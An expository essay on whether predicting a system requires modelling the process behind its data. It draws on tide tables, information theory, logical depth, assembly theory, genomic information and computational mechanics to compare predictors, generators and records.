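# Must a predictor model the process behind its data, and can a simpler system understand a more complex one?

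## The two questions and the terms they need

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, includes two linked questions. Does predicting a system's outputs well require a model of the process that produces them? And can a system understand something more complex than itself? The questions are linked because a system's capacity limits what it can model. If good prediction required a full working copy of the thing predicted, nothing could predict a system larger than itself, and understanding one would seem hopeless too. If a partial copy is enough, or no copy is needed, size may matter much less. The same questions apply to a sailor and the sea, a microbe and its surroundings, or a scientist using a brain to study brains.

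In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. The psychologist Kenneth Craik later proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, gave a similar idea a mathematical form. In 1970 they published a theorem that they interpreted as showing that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1952 that no brain could fully explain itself. Language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, have revived the argument. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes one camp that sees superficial mimicry in these programs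 and another that sees models of the processes behind the data. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

### A tide table and a theory of gravity

A tide table gives the times, and often the heights, of high water at a port. John of Wallingford, a thirteenth-century monk of St Albans, owned a manuscript with such a table for London Bridge. Woodworth (2023), in *Tidal science before and after Newton*, explains that the table puts high water 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crosses the meridian at new and full Moon, and 48 minutes later on each following day. Nobody at the time had a workable account of why the Moon should move the sea. Some writers thought that the Moon blew on the water, others that the Sun and Moon heated it until it swelled. Four centuries later, Galileo proposed a physical theory in which the Earth's own motions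 slosh the oceans about. His theory implied one tide per solar day, but most coasts have two per lunar day, so the rule in John's manuscript predicted the Thames tides better. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, combined measurements on the Thames with his knowledge of the lunar and solar orbits to produce a table for 1683 to 1688, which began four years before Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687.

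So people predicted tides without knowing the cause. Newton's theory explained the cause, but a captain could not use it to work out when to enter Liverpool. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell wrote that the theory explained all the prominent features of the tides then known, including the difference between morning and evening tides. The pull of the Moon and Sun is fairly simple, but the ocean's response to it is complicated and differs from port to port. In a prize essay of 1740, Daniel Bernoulli used Newton's theory to make a general table for coasts with two tides a day. Anyone using the table still needed three things from observations at their own port: the average range of the tide, the delay between new or full Moon and the highest water, and the relative influence of the Moon and Sun.

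Whewell complained that theorists had neglected the data, while the makers of tide tables analysed long series of observations by methods that some families kept secret for generations. Woodworth has since shown that Whewell's best example, the Holden tables for Liverpool, did depend on theory. The Holdens' secret was Bernoulli's method, which they had adjusted using four years of readings by the local dockmaster.

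Modern tide tables also combine astronomy with local measurements. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) adds up 37 cosine curves for each place. Astronomy determines each curve's frequency, but its height and timing at a port must be calculated from water levels recorded there over at least 30 days and preferably a year or more, as NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* explains. NOAA's *Prediction of the Tides* calls it "not feasible" to predict tides from the positions of the Moon and Sun alone. Predictions from the full theory of moving water now come close to the real tides but are not accurate enough for ships in complex estuaries and bays, according to LibreTexts' *Tide Prediction*, an oceanography textbook chapter.

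The St Albans rule follows the Moon, which does drive the tides, so it captured part of the process without explaining why that part mattered. The example shows that prediction is possible without knowing the cause, but not whether it is possible without any structure that matches the process.

This difficulty arose in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong, where much of the disagreement depended on what counts as a model. In *prediction and capacity to represent*, sbenthall (2014) claimed that predicting an agent requires the capacity to represent its internal structure. One commenter answered that people can predict when birds will migrate without knowing anything about the birds' internal structure. Another granted that a statistical model is enough for someone who only observes the agent, but held that anyone who interacts with it needs a causal model. A third pointed out that a predictor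 could be smaller than its target if the target's internal structure is redundant.

### Process, generator, predictor, model

The *generating process* is the system that produces the observed data, including the system's hidden states and rules. A *generator* is any machine whose outputs have the same statistics as the data from that process, whether or not it works the same way inside. A *predictor* assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the past ones. A *model* of a process is an internal structure whose states and changes correspond to those of the process at a chosen level of detail.

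A sticky coin repeats its previous face with probability 0.55. In this example, the process behind it is a croupier with two weighted coins, one favouring heads and one favouring tails, who always tosses the coin that favours the last face. A machine could produce the same pattern by making a secret decision before every toss. Nine times in ten it tosses a fair coin, and one time in ten it repeats the last face. The chance of a repeat is still 0.55 (0.1 plus half of 0.9), so nobody could distinguish the machine from the croupier using a record of heads and tails, however long. The machine generates the data perfectly but is a wrong account of the process. A predictor doesn't need to model the weighted coins or the secret decisions, because the last face is enough to give the 0.55 probability of a repeat.

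The secret decision also shows how generating differs from predicting. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) requires a predictor to give the exact probabilities of the future for any given past, and a generator only to draw samples with those probabilities. A generator can therefore have states that its past outputs do not reveal. In this example, an onlooker cannot know whether the machine has already decided on a repeat. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) classifies such machines as generators but not predictors.

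People use "having a model" even more loosely, in at least three senses of different strength. In the weakest sense, a system has a model if it gets the outputs right. Li and colleagues describe a program that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

A stronger sense requires a structure inside the system that corresponds to the process. In Li and colleagues' formal version, a simple function applied to the system's *internal state* (the present condition of its hidden parts) must recover a simplified state of the world, such as the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the position itself. Li and colleagues also check that no equally simple function recovers the same thing from the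 raw input, since in that case the system has contributed nothing.

A system can contain a corresponding structure without using it, and the strongest sense requires that the system use it. Researchers can test this by changing the structure and observing what the system does. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network that had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote negative text, and at another value it wrote positive text. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation proposed by the philosopher Harding. The first two are that the state carries information about a feature and that the system uses that information for its task, and the third concerns misrepresentation. In *Use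 and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues add two conditions between carrying information and using it. The information must be relevant to the system's goals, and it must be in a format the system can process. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry the identity of an object, but the brain has to do a lot of processing before that identity is easy to read off. Baker and colleagues do not treat the stricter notions as more correct, and think that different research projects need different ones.

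A *world model* is a model of an environment that says what follows from each available action in each state. Usage varies: Li and colleagues leave actions out, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that the term is applied both to tools for prediction and to representations meant for understanding. *Understanding* here means a grasp of how a system works that supports explanation and answers about changed conditions. Some philosophers require less. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) holds that an agent understands a property of a system if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the system, and supports reliable prediction. Such understanding comes in degrees, and pure memorisation provides none. A monk who had mastered the London Bridge rule would probably understand something about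 the timing of tides in Freeborn's sense, but not in the fuller sense used here, because he could not have said why the rule held or what might make it fail.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual score for a probability forecast is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the coin is stickier and repeats its last face with probability 0.9. A forecaster who gives a repeat probability 0.9 loses 0.15 bits when the face repeats and 3.32 bits when it does not, an average of 0.47 bits per toss. A forecaster who always says 0.5 loses 1 bit per toss, and an overconfident one who says 0.99 loses 0.68 bits on average.

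Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper Scoring Rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The absolute difference is not strictly proper, because under it the forecaster of the sticky coin would do best to state a probability of 1 instead of the true 0.9. Since log loss is strictly proper, the best possible expected log loss guarantees that the probabilities are right, but it doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at them.

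The floor of 0.47 bits is an *entropy*, the average uncertainty of an outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. So does the sticky coin for someone who has not seen the last toss, because heads and tails are equally common in the long run. Seeing the last toss reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The *mutual information* between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, so between one toss and the next it is 0.53 bits. *Average prediction error* here means how far a forecaster falls short of the best possible forecasts, in bits, averaged over all time steps. It equals the mutual information, 0.53 bits, for the forecaster who always says 0.5, and is 0.21 bits for the overconfident forecaster.

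A predictor can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in rare cases. Suppose that one toss in ten thousand obeys a rule that fixes its outcome, and that a forecaster who has missed the rule predicts 0.5 on those tosses. The error is one bit on each of those tosses, but only a ten-thousandth of a bit when averaged over all tosses. Similarly, a tide table can be accurate on average but badly wrong during a storm surge, which the 37 curves leave out. Whether a good predictor must have captured some part of a process can therefore depend on whether "good" refers to the average or the worst case.

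It also depends on where the test takes place. Eighteenth-century mariners from north-western Europe described a tide by two numbers, its rise and fall and the lag of high water behind the Moon at new and full Moon. These were enough at home, where the two daily tides are much alike. The two tides differ along the Queensland coast, which puzzled James Cook, and Woodworth names this inequality as a factor in the near sinking of the *Endeavour* in June 1770. Years of good predictions in the English Channel were no evidence that the same method would work in Queensland. Freeborn describes the same risk for machine learning systems, which may predict accurately only within the range of their training data.

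### Four meanings of "simpler"

One system can be simpler than another in several ways, and whether it can predict or understand the more complex one depends on the measure of simplicity. One measure is the *number of states* the system can be in. Another is its *memory in bits*, which is the entropy of the state it occupies, so states it rarely visits add little. A third is *program length*, the basis of *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A fourth is *computing time*, the number of steps the system needs to reach its answer.

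For the 0.55 coin, the machine with more states can need less memory. The best predictor has to remember the last face, so it has two equally likely states and needs 1 bit of memory. The machine with the secret decisions, a design that Ruebeck and colleagues credit to Löhr, has three states: heads to come, tails to come, and fair toss to come. It needs only 0.57 bits because it spends nine-tenths of its time in the last state. Ruebeck and colleagues then found a two-state generator that needs even less memory. The mutual information between the coin's past and future is only 0.007 bits. According to *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017), the mutual information between any process's past and future never exceeds the memory needed to generate the process, which never exceeds the memory needed to predict it. Löhr's design doesn't always need less memory than the predictor,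 however. For the coin that repeats with probability 0.9, it needs 1.52 bits, so the predictor has both fewer states and less memory.

A short program can need unlimited memory or an impractical amount of time. A few lines of code can print the digits of π indefinitely, but a machine with a fixed, finite number of states and no external memory cannot, because it would eventually return to an earlier state and start repeating itself, and the digits of π never settle into a cycle. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end is easy to write, but no computer could finish its search for the first move.

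## What products record about the processes that made them

Anyone who cannot observe a process directly has to learn about it from what it produces. A photograph of a cactus, for example, suggests dry ground. Peck and Waxman (2025) point out in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that the inference also runs the other way, because dry ground makes cacti more likely. An elaborate object is one of an enormous number of possible arrangements, almost none of which would come about by chance. Something made this arrangement more likely than the others, and a different origin would probably have favoured a different arrangement, so the object is evidence about its origin. A text is evidence about its causes for the same reason.

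The argument depends on different origins leading to different products. Sometimes they don't, as with the croupier and the machine with secret decisions. When a product does carry information about its source, we still have to ask how much.

### Why information about a source shrinks

Suppose that a source X affects Y, that Y affects Z, and that X has no other route to Z. X might be an ancestor's trait, Y the same trait in a descendant, and Z the trait in a later descendant. The *data-processing inequality* states that Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does:

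I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I is the mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Macroscopic Chaos Emerging from the Chemical Master Equation* (2026) gives a short proof, which adds up the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because X affects Z only through Y. So I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z), which cannot be negative. A perfect copy of Y keeps all of Y's information about X, but no later step can restore information about X that an earlier step lost.

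Analysis is also a later step. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) warns that no amount of processing makes up for insufficient data, though it can reduce the effect of noise or make a calculation manageable. A second source of information can help. For example, someone who knows how desert plants store water will learn more from the photograph of the cactus than someone who doesn't.

The loss can be fast. Suppose a trait is either pale or dark and switches with probability 0.01 in each generation. If the ancestor was equally likely to be either, a descendant t generations later matches it with probability ½ + ½(0.98)ᵗ. Out of a possible 1 bit of information about the ancestor's form, the descendant's form carries 0.92 bits after one generation, 0.56 bits after ten, and about 0.013 bits after 100, when the two match with probability 0.57. After that, each generation removes about 4%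 of what remains.

### When the past becomes unknowable

Laplace thought that his imagined intelligence would see the past as clearly as the future. Sober and Steel (2013) reply in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* that determinism is not enough to make the past knowable. If two different pasts lead to the same present, even perfect knowledge of the present and the laws of nature cannot reveal which one occurred. For example, marbles released from different points on the rim of a bowl all come to rest at the bottom. Determinism isn't necessary for learning about the past either, since a process that involves chance can still leave strong evidence.

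Sober and Steel explain that in a large class of chance processes, information about the past shrinks exponentially and approaches zero as time goes on. In these processes, the probabilities of change stay fixed, the system can get from any state to any other, it doesn't run in a strict cycle, and its next state depends only on its present one. The information usually never reaches zero, so the past doesn't become unknowable in principle, but the evidence eventually becomes too weak to use. Some processes do lose all the information in a finite number of steps, while others always keep some. For example, a population without mutation eventually consists entirely of one variant and stays that way, and this final state carries some information about the starting population, however long ago that was.

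How much a population's present state can tell us about its past depends on how a trait spread. Suppose that all 100 members of a population now have trait A, and that a biologist wants to know whether 50 of them or only 5 had it in the distant past. Sober and Steel give formulas for how much more probable the present state is if 50 had it than if 5 did. A common convention treats a ratio of 8 as the threshold for strong evidence. If A gave its bearers an advantage of about 10%, the ratio is only 2.4, because A would probably have taken over from either start. If A made no difference and spread by luck, the ratio is 10. If A was a disadvantage of about 10%, the ratio is roughly 190.

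Darwin similarly wrote that adaptive characters are almost valueless for classifying animals, because unrelated lines can adapt to similar conditions and come to look alike. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are useful in water. Useless or harmful similarities are better evidence of a shared ancestor. However, selection doesn't always hide the past. Sober and Steel found that when selection favours whichever trait is already in the majority, the result is more informative about the past than it would be under chance alone, at least when one of the hypotheses being compared starts with trait A in the minority.

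Branching counteracts this loss of information. If a hundred lineages evolved separately from the ancestor with the pale or dark trait, each would have the ancestor's trait with probability 0.57 after 100 generations, but the majority trait among them would match the ancestor's about 91% of the time. An ancient ancestor with many living descendants can therefore be easier to reconstruct than a recent one with few. Fossils are of limited help because they may come from extinct relatives instead of ancestors, seldom preserve anything but hard parts, and also degrade.

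### Signs of a long history

An object that has lost most of the details of its past may still show that it had a long one. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, tried to make this precise with *logical depth*. He treats short programs that produce an object as its most plausible explanations, and measures the object's depth by how long they take to run. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, doesn't measure this kind of history because it is highest for random strings, which need only a series of coin tosses to produce.

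In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Those s bits measure how large a coincidence it would take for the object to have arisen quickly. If s is 100, the coincidence is like guessing 100 coin tosses correctly. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A random string is also shallow, because a program that lists it can't be shortened much. A short program takes a long time to reach digits far along in π, and a program that lists those digits is much longer than it needs to be.

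Bennett proved that a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. A single bacterium can soon fill a flask of sterile broth with a dense culture, which is consistent with the proof because the bacterium was already deep. Even a single molecule of DNA contains evidence of a long evolution. The Sun, by contrast, is old but retains few details of its past. Its ratio of hydrogen to helium indicates its age, but its hot, turbulent gas probably erases evidence of where past sunspots were fairly quickly. A deep object can become shallow again once the evidence of its history has degraded.

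Depth measures an object's most plausible history, which need not be its actual one. *Measuring complexity* (2019) gives the example of a protein. A very long program could list the positions of its parts and finish quickly, while a much shorter program would have to run for a long time. The protein's actual history goes back to the beginning of life, or of the universe, and the definition of depth doesn't specify where to start. There is also no general way to prove that an object is shallow. Finally, an object that would set off a long computation isn't evidence that anyone has carried it out. The short program for perfect chess, for example, determines an enormous search that may never have been run.

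Phil and Rebecca Maguire (2011), in *Understanding the complexity of the mind*, speculate that the mind is deep and that nobody could therefore ever finish understanding it. Depth alone doesn't imply this, because the digits of π are also deep and a few lines of code can generate all of them.

*Assembly theory* is an attempt to find evidence of history in real molecules. The *assembly index* of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. With letters as the parts, BANANA takes four steps: make BA, make NA, join them into BANA, and add NA again. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) argues that the number of possible molecules grows at least exponentially with complexity, so undirected chemistry should rarely produce a detectable amount of any particular complex one. According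 to the theory, many copies of a complex molecule are therefore strong evidence of selection, though a single copy might be a fluke. Chemists can estimate the index by mass spectrometry and two other laboratory techniques, and according to *Metrology of Complexity* (2026), they can do so without first knowing the molecule's structure. Measuring the complexity of minerals is still an open problem.

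Critics think the assembly index is an old idea under a new name. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) presents a proof that the theory is equivalent to Shannon entropy, using LZ compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. It reports that these methods also separate organic from non-organic molecules, and it denies that assembly theory explains selection or evolution. The theory's supporters answer that their measure is based on physical causation, whereas compression depends on an arbitrary choice of description language. If ordinary compression sorts the samples equally well, successful sorting is not evidence for assembly theory in particular, though it still supports the broader claim that molecules carry a mark of their origin. Neither side's measure can show what was selected for, or where, and the best place to look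 for that is the genome.

### How selection puts information into genomes

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast natural selection accumulates information. He measured information by how improbable a result would be by chance. For example, a variant carried by one individual in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over a population by luck alone. If selection ensures that it takes over, the gain is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. During the replacement, bearers of the old variant leave fewer descendants. Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to this reproductive loss, the *substitutional load*. He assumed a load of 0.199, which corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. With one generation a year, this comes to on the order of 100 million bits, or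 about 12 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

Kimura's figure is a total for a whole line of descent. The physicist Christoph Adami measures information at individual sites in a gene, using the variation among living organisms. In *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (2011), he defines the information at a site as the maximum entropy minus the entropy found across the population. DNA has four letters, so an unconstrained site has the maximum entropy of 2 bits. Selection makes some letters rarer by removing the organisms that carry them. If 97% of individuals have one letter at a site and 1% have each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits and the site holds about 1.76 bits of information. If all four letters are equally common, the site holds no information.

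Adding up the information at each site separately can miss a lot of it. Adami looked at 33 sequences of an *E. coli* bacterium's gene for transfer RNA, a molecule that helps to build proteins. The letters at position 28 vary so much that the site holds only 0.23 bits by itself. Position 42 varies just as much, but its letter is always the partner of the one at position 28, because the two sites bind when the molecule folds. Together the two sites hold 2.23 bits, mostly in the pairing, but adding their separate values gives only 0.47 bits.

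Proteins have weaker links between sites, so adding up the information at each site is a reasonable first approximation. Adami did this for the homeodomain, a stretch of 57 amino acids in proteins that help lay out an animal's body. The rodent and primate versions each hold about 110 bits out of a possible 246. The two lineages separated about 100 million years ago, and the information is now distributed somewhat differently along the protein, but the totals agree within statistical error.

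For Adami, this information is always about an environment. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, an earlier paper by Adami and Nicolas Cerf, calls the information content of a genome without an environment "a meaningless concept". Selection keeps variants that do well in the environment and removes the rest. *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, by Adami, Ofria and Collier, compares selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts molecules, and argues that genomic complexity must increase as long as the environment stays fixed. When the environment changes, that complexity usually falls, even though the genome's sequence is still the same.

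Peck and Waxman have a more basic objection to counting sites under selection. They use the NK model, in which a population starts with a random genome and evolves by single-letter changes until any further change would make it less fit. If each site affects fitness independently, the population always reaches the one best genome, so the final sequence reflects which letter the environment favors at every site and contains no information about the starting sequence.

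Suppose instead that every site affects the influence of every other. A bacterium with 5,000,000 sites gets stuck after about 17 changes, on a minor peak close to where it began. Selection will remove a mutation at any site, so the counting method gives 10 million bits of information about the environment. Yet selection has altered only about one letter in 300,000, so nearly all of the sequence is a record of its random starting point. Peck and Waxman propose to measure information by how small a fraction of all possible types are at least as fit as the one observed. On that measure, the genome holds roughly two dozen bits. Real genomes fall between the two extremes, and interactions between sites are common in living things.

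### How fast information accumulates, and what it costs to keep

Counting sites can also miss information, because selection may act on a site too weakly for anyone to detect. The definition that Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use avoids both problems. It compares the probability ψ of each possible outcome under selection with its probability φ without selection:

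D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ).

Selection has contributed 2n bits to a genome if it would fix the same letters at n sites every time evolution was rerun under the same conditions. Letters that would differ in each rerun add nothing to this total.

Hledík and colleagues proved that the information gained in a generation cannot exceed kNC, where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C measures, in bits, how unequally individuals reproduce. With 10,000 individuals, two parents and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate would fill a tenth of the human genome, whose maximum capacity is about 6 billion bits. They think it unlikely that this ever happened, since some of the selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.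 Still, their limit is N times those of Kimura and later authors.

The difference comes from weak selection. If only the carriers of a new variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but selection has to determine the parent of every individual in that generation, even though only the final outcome matters. This yields only one bit per unit of cost. A slight advantage only raises the odds that the variant eventually takes over and leaves most of the route to chance, which can yield up to N bits per unit of cost. Kimura's calculation left out chance, so it did not account for this more efficient form of selection.

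Information also has to be maintained, because copying errors erode it. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky used this to argue that selection can maintain only a limited amount of information in a genome. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation, so a genome with 100 million meaningful letters gains about one harmful error each generation, which selection has to remove. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* puts the limit at 25 megabytes and traces the idea back to Kimura or earlier.

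Hledík and colleagues recover a limit of this kind when selection at each site is strong. When selection is weak and organisms mix their genes through sex, the limit per unit of the cost of selection rises by a factor of up to about N. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, each of which had two variants, one slightly better than the other. Selection shifted the odds at each site only slightly, by 0.088 bits, but together the sites maintained 88 bits at a very low cost of selection. A genome could thus hold a great deal of information even if each letter holds very little. How much real genomes hold is still unknown. These limits also apply only to the amount of information, and don't determine which facts about the environment anyone could recover from it.

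### What a genome reveals about ancestral environments

The biologist Richard Dawkins (2017), in the essay *The Genetic Book of the Dead*, compares an animal's adaptations to keys and its ancestors' environments to the locks they fitted. A zoologist who has the key should be able to reconstruct the lock. Dawkins expects a camel's genome to describe recent deserts most fully, but also the Devonian seas where its remote ancestors lived. The ancestors of the Galápagos giant tortoise moved from water to land, back to water and back to land, so its genome should contain a layer for each of these four stages, like a manuscript written over several times. In a book of the same title, Dawkins (2024) adds that the older writing is still there, however hard it may be to decipher.

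Some facts about where an animal's ancestors lived are easy to read from its body. The horned lizard of the Mojave has a back that looks like sand and small stones, and webbed feet indicate water. Genomes also contain facts about populations. Yan Wong, Dawkins's co-author, inferred from Dawkins's genome that the population of his ancestors shrank sharply about 60,000 years ago, probably when people migrated out of Africa.

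Beyond such cases, Dawkins concedes that nobody can yet translate DNA into a description of an ancient environment. He proposes listing unrelated mammals that live in water, such as whales, otters and water shrews, making similar lists for deserts, treetops and burrows, and having a computer look for features that each group shares. This makes good use of Darwin's point, because traits that evolve repeatedly in similar places are good evidence of surroundings even though they are poor evidence of kinship. However, the method depends on animals whose environments zoologists already know, so it offers no obvious way to interpret the older layers, which have no living examples to compare.

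The problem is more serious for the older layers. A letter that no longer matters to survival drifts, and the data-processing inequality applies to it just as it does to the pale or dark trait. At one error per 100 million letters, and if all changes are equally likely, such a letter keeps 1.4 of its 2 bits about the ancestral letter after 10 million generations, 0.13 bits after 100 million, and almost nothing after a billion. The camel's ancestors left the water more than 350 million years ago, which is probably at least 100 million generations. Combining evidence from many letters and many living relatives makes the loss less severe. But these figures are for information about the ancestor's DNA, and the information about its environment can only be less. Letters that still matter to survival last much longer, but because they last by being useful now, they may be weak evidence of whether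 the ancestors used them in a sea or a desert.

The best evidence of ancient conditions should therefore be traits that later conditions would not have produced but could not easily undo. Whales have fins suited to their life in water, but they breathe air with lungs and have no gills. This combination makes little sense unless their ancestors lived on land.

Different histories can also leave identical genomes. When sites act independently, as in the simpler version of the NK model, every starting point leads to the same final sequence. A lineage that adapts to cold and then to drought can end up with the same genome as one that met the drought first, if the two adaptations involve separate sites. A letter that mutates and later mutates back leaves no trace of either event. An environment affects the genome through selection only where it affects survival or reproduction. For instance, the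 colour of the flowers above a blind burrowing animal leaves no trace if nothing in the animal's life depends on it.

The record is also an average. Selection shapes the whole gene pool of a species, so the book of the dead describes the world of no particular ancestor, as *Skeptic* magazine summarises Dawkins's point. The ichthyologist Prosanta Chakrabarty, who reviewed the book for the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), notes that most individual genes often give a false history of species' relationships. He found Dawkins's central idea unconvincing and impractical, which seems right for the ancient seas but too harsh for recent environments. Dawkins's claim that "the information, I believe, is all there" cannot be literally true of a process that loses information, and how much is left will differ from one fact to another.

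### Records and models in use

Dawkins also claims that an animal, with its genome, embodies a model of past environments, "a model that it uses" in effect to predict the future. He describes these predictions as unconscious, "as-if" ones. He uses "model" in an engineer's sense, which is very broad: two systems are models of each other if the same mathematics governs both, as with a pendulum and an electronic oscillator.

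The definition used here requires states and changes that correspond to those of the process. The horned lizard's skin partly meets the requirement for states, since its pattern resembles the ground, but it has no corresponding changes. If the lizard strays onto a golf green, its back still looks like sand, and a bird of prey soon catches it. Selection has fitted the skin to one kind of place, and nothing in the pattern determines what the lizard should do in another.

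The lizard doesn't use its skin as information about the desert either. The pattern helps it survive by looking like sand to predators, and would work equally well if the lizard couldn't detect it. Similarly, tree rings record wet and dry years, and a scientist can use them to reconstruct past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use them to prepare for the next drought. If the camel's DNA does contain some trace of a Devonian sea, it is a record in the same sense. A zoologist with enough other genomes for comparison might learn about the sea from it, but the camel can't.

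Dawkins compares the genome to a sound wave drawn on paper. The line contains all the information about the spoken word, but a person looking at it cannot tell what the word is, while someone who hears the same wave recognises it immediately. The comparison supports his claim that information can be present but unread. It also shows that a record lacks a mechanism to extract the information and act on it.

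Cells read genes as instructions for making molecules. That can produce something closer to a model if the molecules form a mechanism whose response to present conditions fits what usually comes next, as in microbes that have evolved to anticipate changes in their surroundings. Dawkins's best example is a gull riding the updraughts at a Cornish cliff, adjusting its wings, tail and head as the wind changes. He imagines a zoologist who puts electrodes in its brain and obtains a running commentary on the eddies. The commentary would show that the gull's brain activity corresponds to the wind. To show that the gull uses this activity, the zoologist would have to alter it and see whether the wings moved to suit a wind that wasn't there.

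## How much a predictor must remember about its source

A predictor that kept every observation would need a memory that grew without limit. How much it can forget depends on how accurate its forecasts have to be. Exact prediction, which means giving the true probabilities for every future, requires a minimum amount of memory, and for some very simple sources that minimum is infinite. If small errors are acceptable, a predictor can work with far less memory.

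### Grouping pasts by the futures they imply

Suppose that a lighthouse is dark for two seconds, lit for one, and repeats this forever. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) gives a procedure for working out what someone predicting it has to remember. The first step is to group all the pasts that imply the same probabilities for the next observation. Pasts that end with two dark seconds go in one group, because a flash comes next. All other pasts go in another, because darkness comes next. The second step is to split any group whose members imply different probabilities for the next two observations. Pasts that end with a flash are followed by two dark seconds, while pasts that end with a flash and one dark second are followed by darkness and then a flash, so the second group splits in two. The procedure then does the same for the next three observations, the next four,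 and so on. For the lighthouse nothing else splits, and three groups remain.

A *causal state* of a process is a group of histories that all imply the same probabilities for the future. A fair coin has only one, since its past flips don't affect later ones. A coin that switches face with probability 0.4 has two, one for histories that end in heads and one for histories that end in tails.

An exact predictor has to distinguish at least the causal states. Its forecast depends only on its memory, so if its memory were the same after two pasts with different futures, it would give the same forecast after both, and at least one would be wrong. Löhr (2010), in *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures*, proved that this also holds for predictors that use chance to decide what to store. Anyone who could inspect an exact predictor's memory could work out the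 causal state. A predictor may also track more than it needs to, such as whether the number of tosses so far is odd or even, but this doesn't improve its forecasts.

The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of its causal states, which is the least memory, in bits, that an exact predictor needs on average. The lighthouse's three states are equally common, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The *excess entropy* is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. For the lighthouse this is also 1.58 bits, because the past reveals where the lighthouse is in its cycle, which determines its whole future.

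The coin has a statistical complexity of 1 bit, because its two causal states are equally common, but an excess entropy of only about 0.03 bits. Knowing the last face reduces the entropy of the next toss from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, and gives no further information about later tosses once the next one is known. An exact predictor must therefore store a whole bit to gain 0.03 bits of information about the future. The memory required stays at 1 bit as the coin gets closer to fair. If the coin switches with probability 0.49, the past gives only 0.0003 bits of information about the future, but the predictor still has to store the last face. It needs no memory only if the probability is exactly 0.5.

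### Why a generator can need less memory

Ruebeck and colleagues ask whether a mouse generating a path to escape a fox could need less memory than the fox needs to predict that path. For the coin that switches with probability 0.4, generating does take less memory than predicting. Löhr's generator, the machine with secret decisions, now tosses a fair coin with probability 0.8 and otherwise repeats the last face. It spends 0.8 of its time in the fair-toss state and 0.1 in each of the other two, so it needs 0.92 bits of memory.

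The two-state generator that Ruebeck and colleagues found is the smallest possible for coins of this kind. For the 0.4 coin, the generator uses a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. After heads, it always tosses this coin. After tails, it tosses the coin with probability 2/3 and otherwise writes "tails" without tossing. The probability of a second tails is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as required. The generator is about to write tails without a toss a sixth of the time, so its state has an entropy of 0.65 bits.

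This design needs less memory than the exact predictor at every switching probability between 0 and 0.5. The saving is greatest when the coin is nearly fair, so a mouse running almost at random would have the largest advantage over the fox. At a switching probability of 0.49, the generator needs about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for the predictor.

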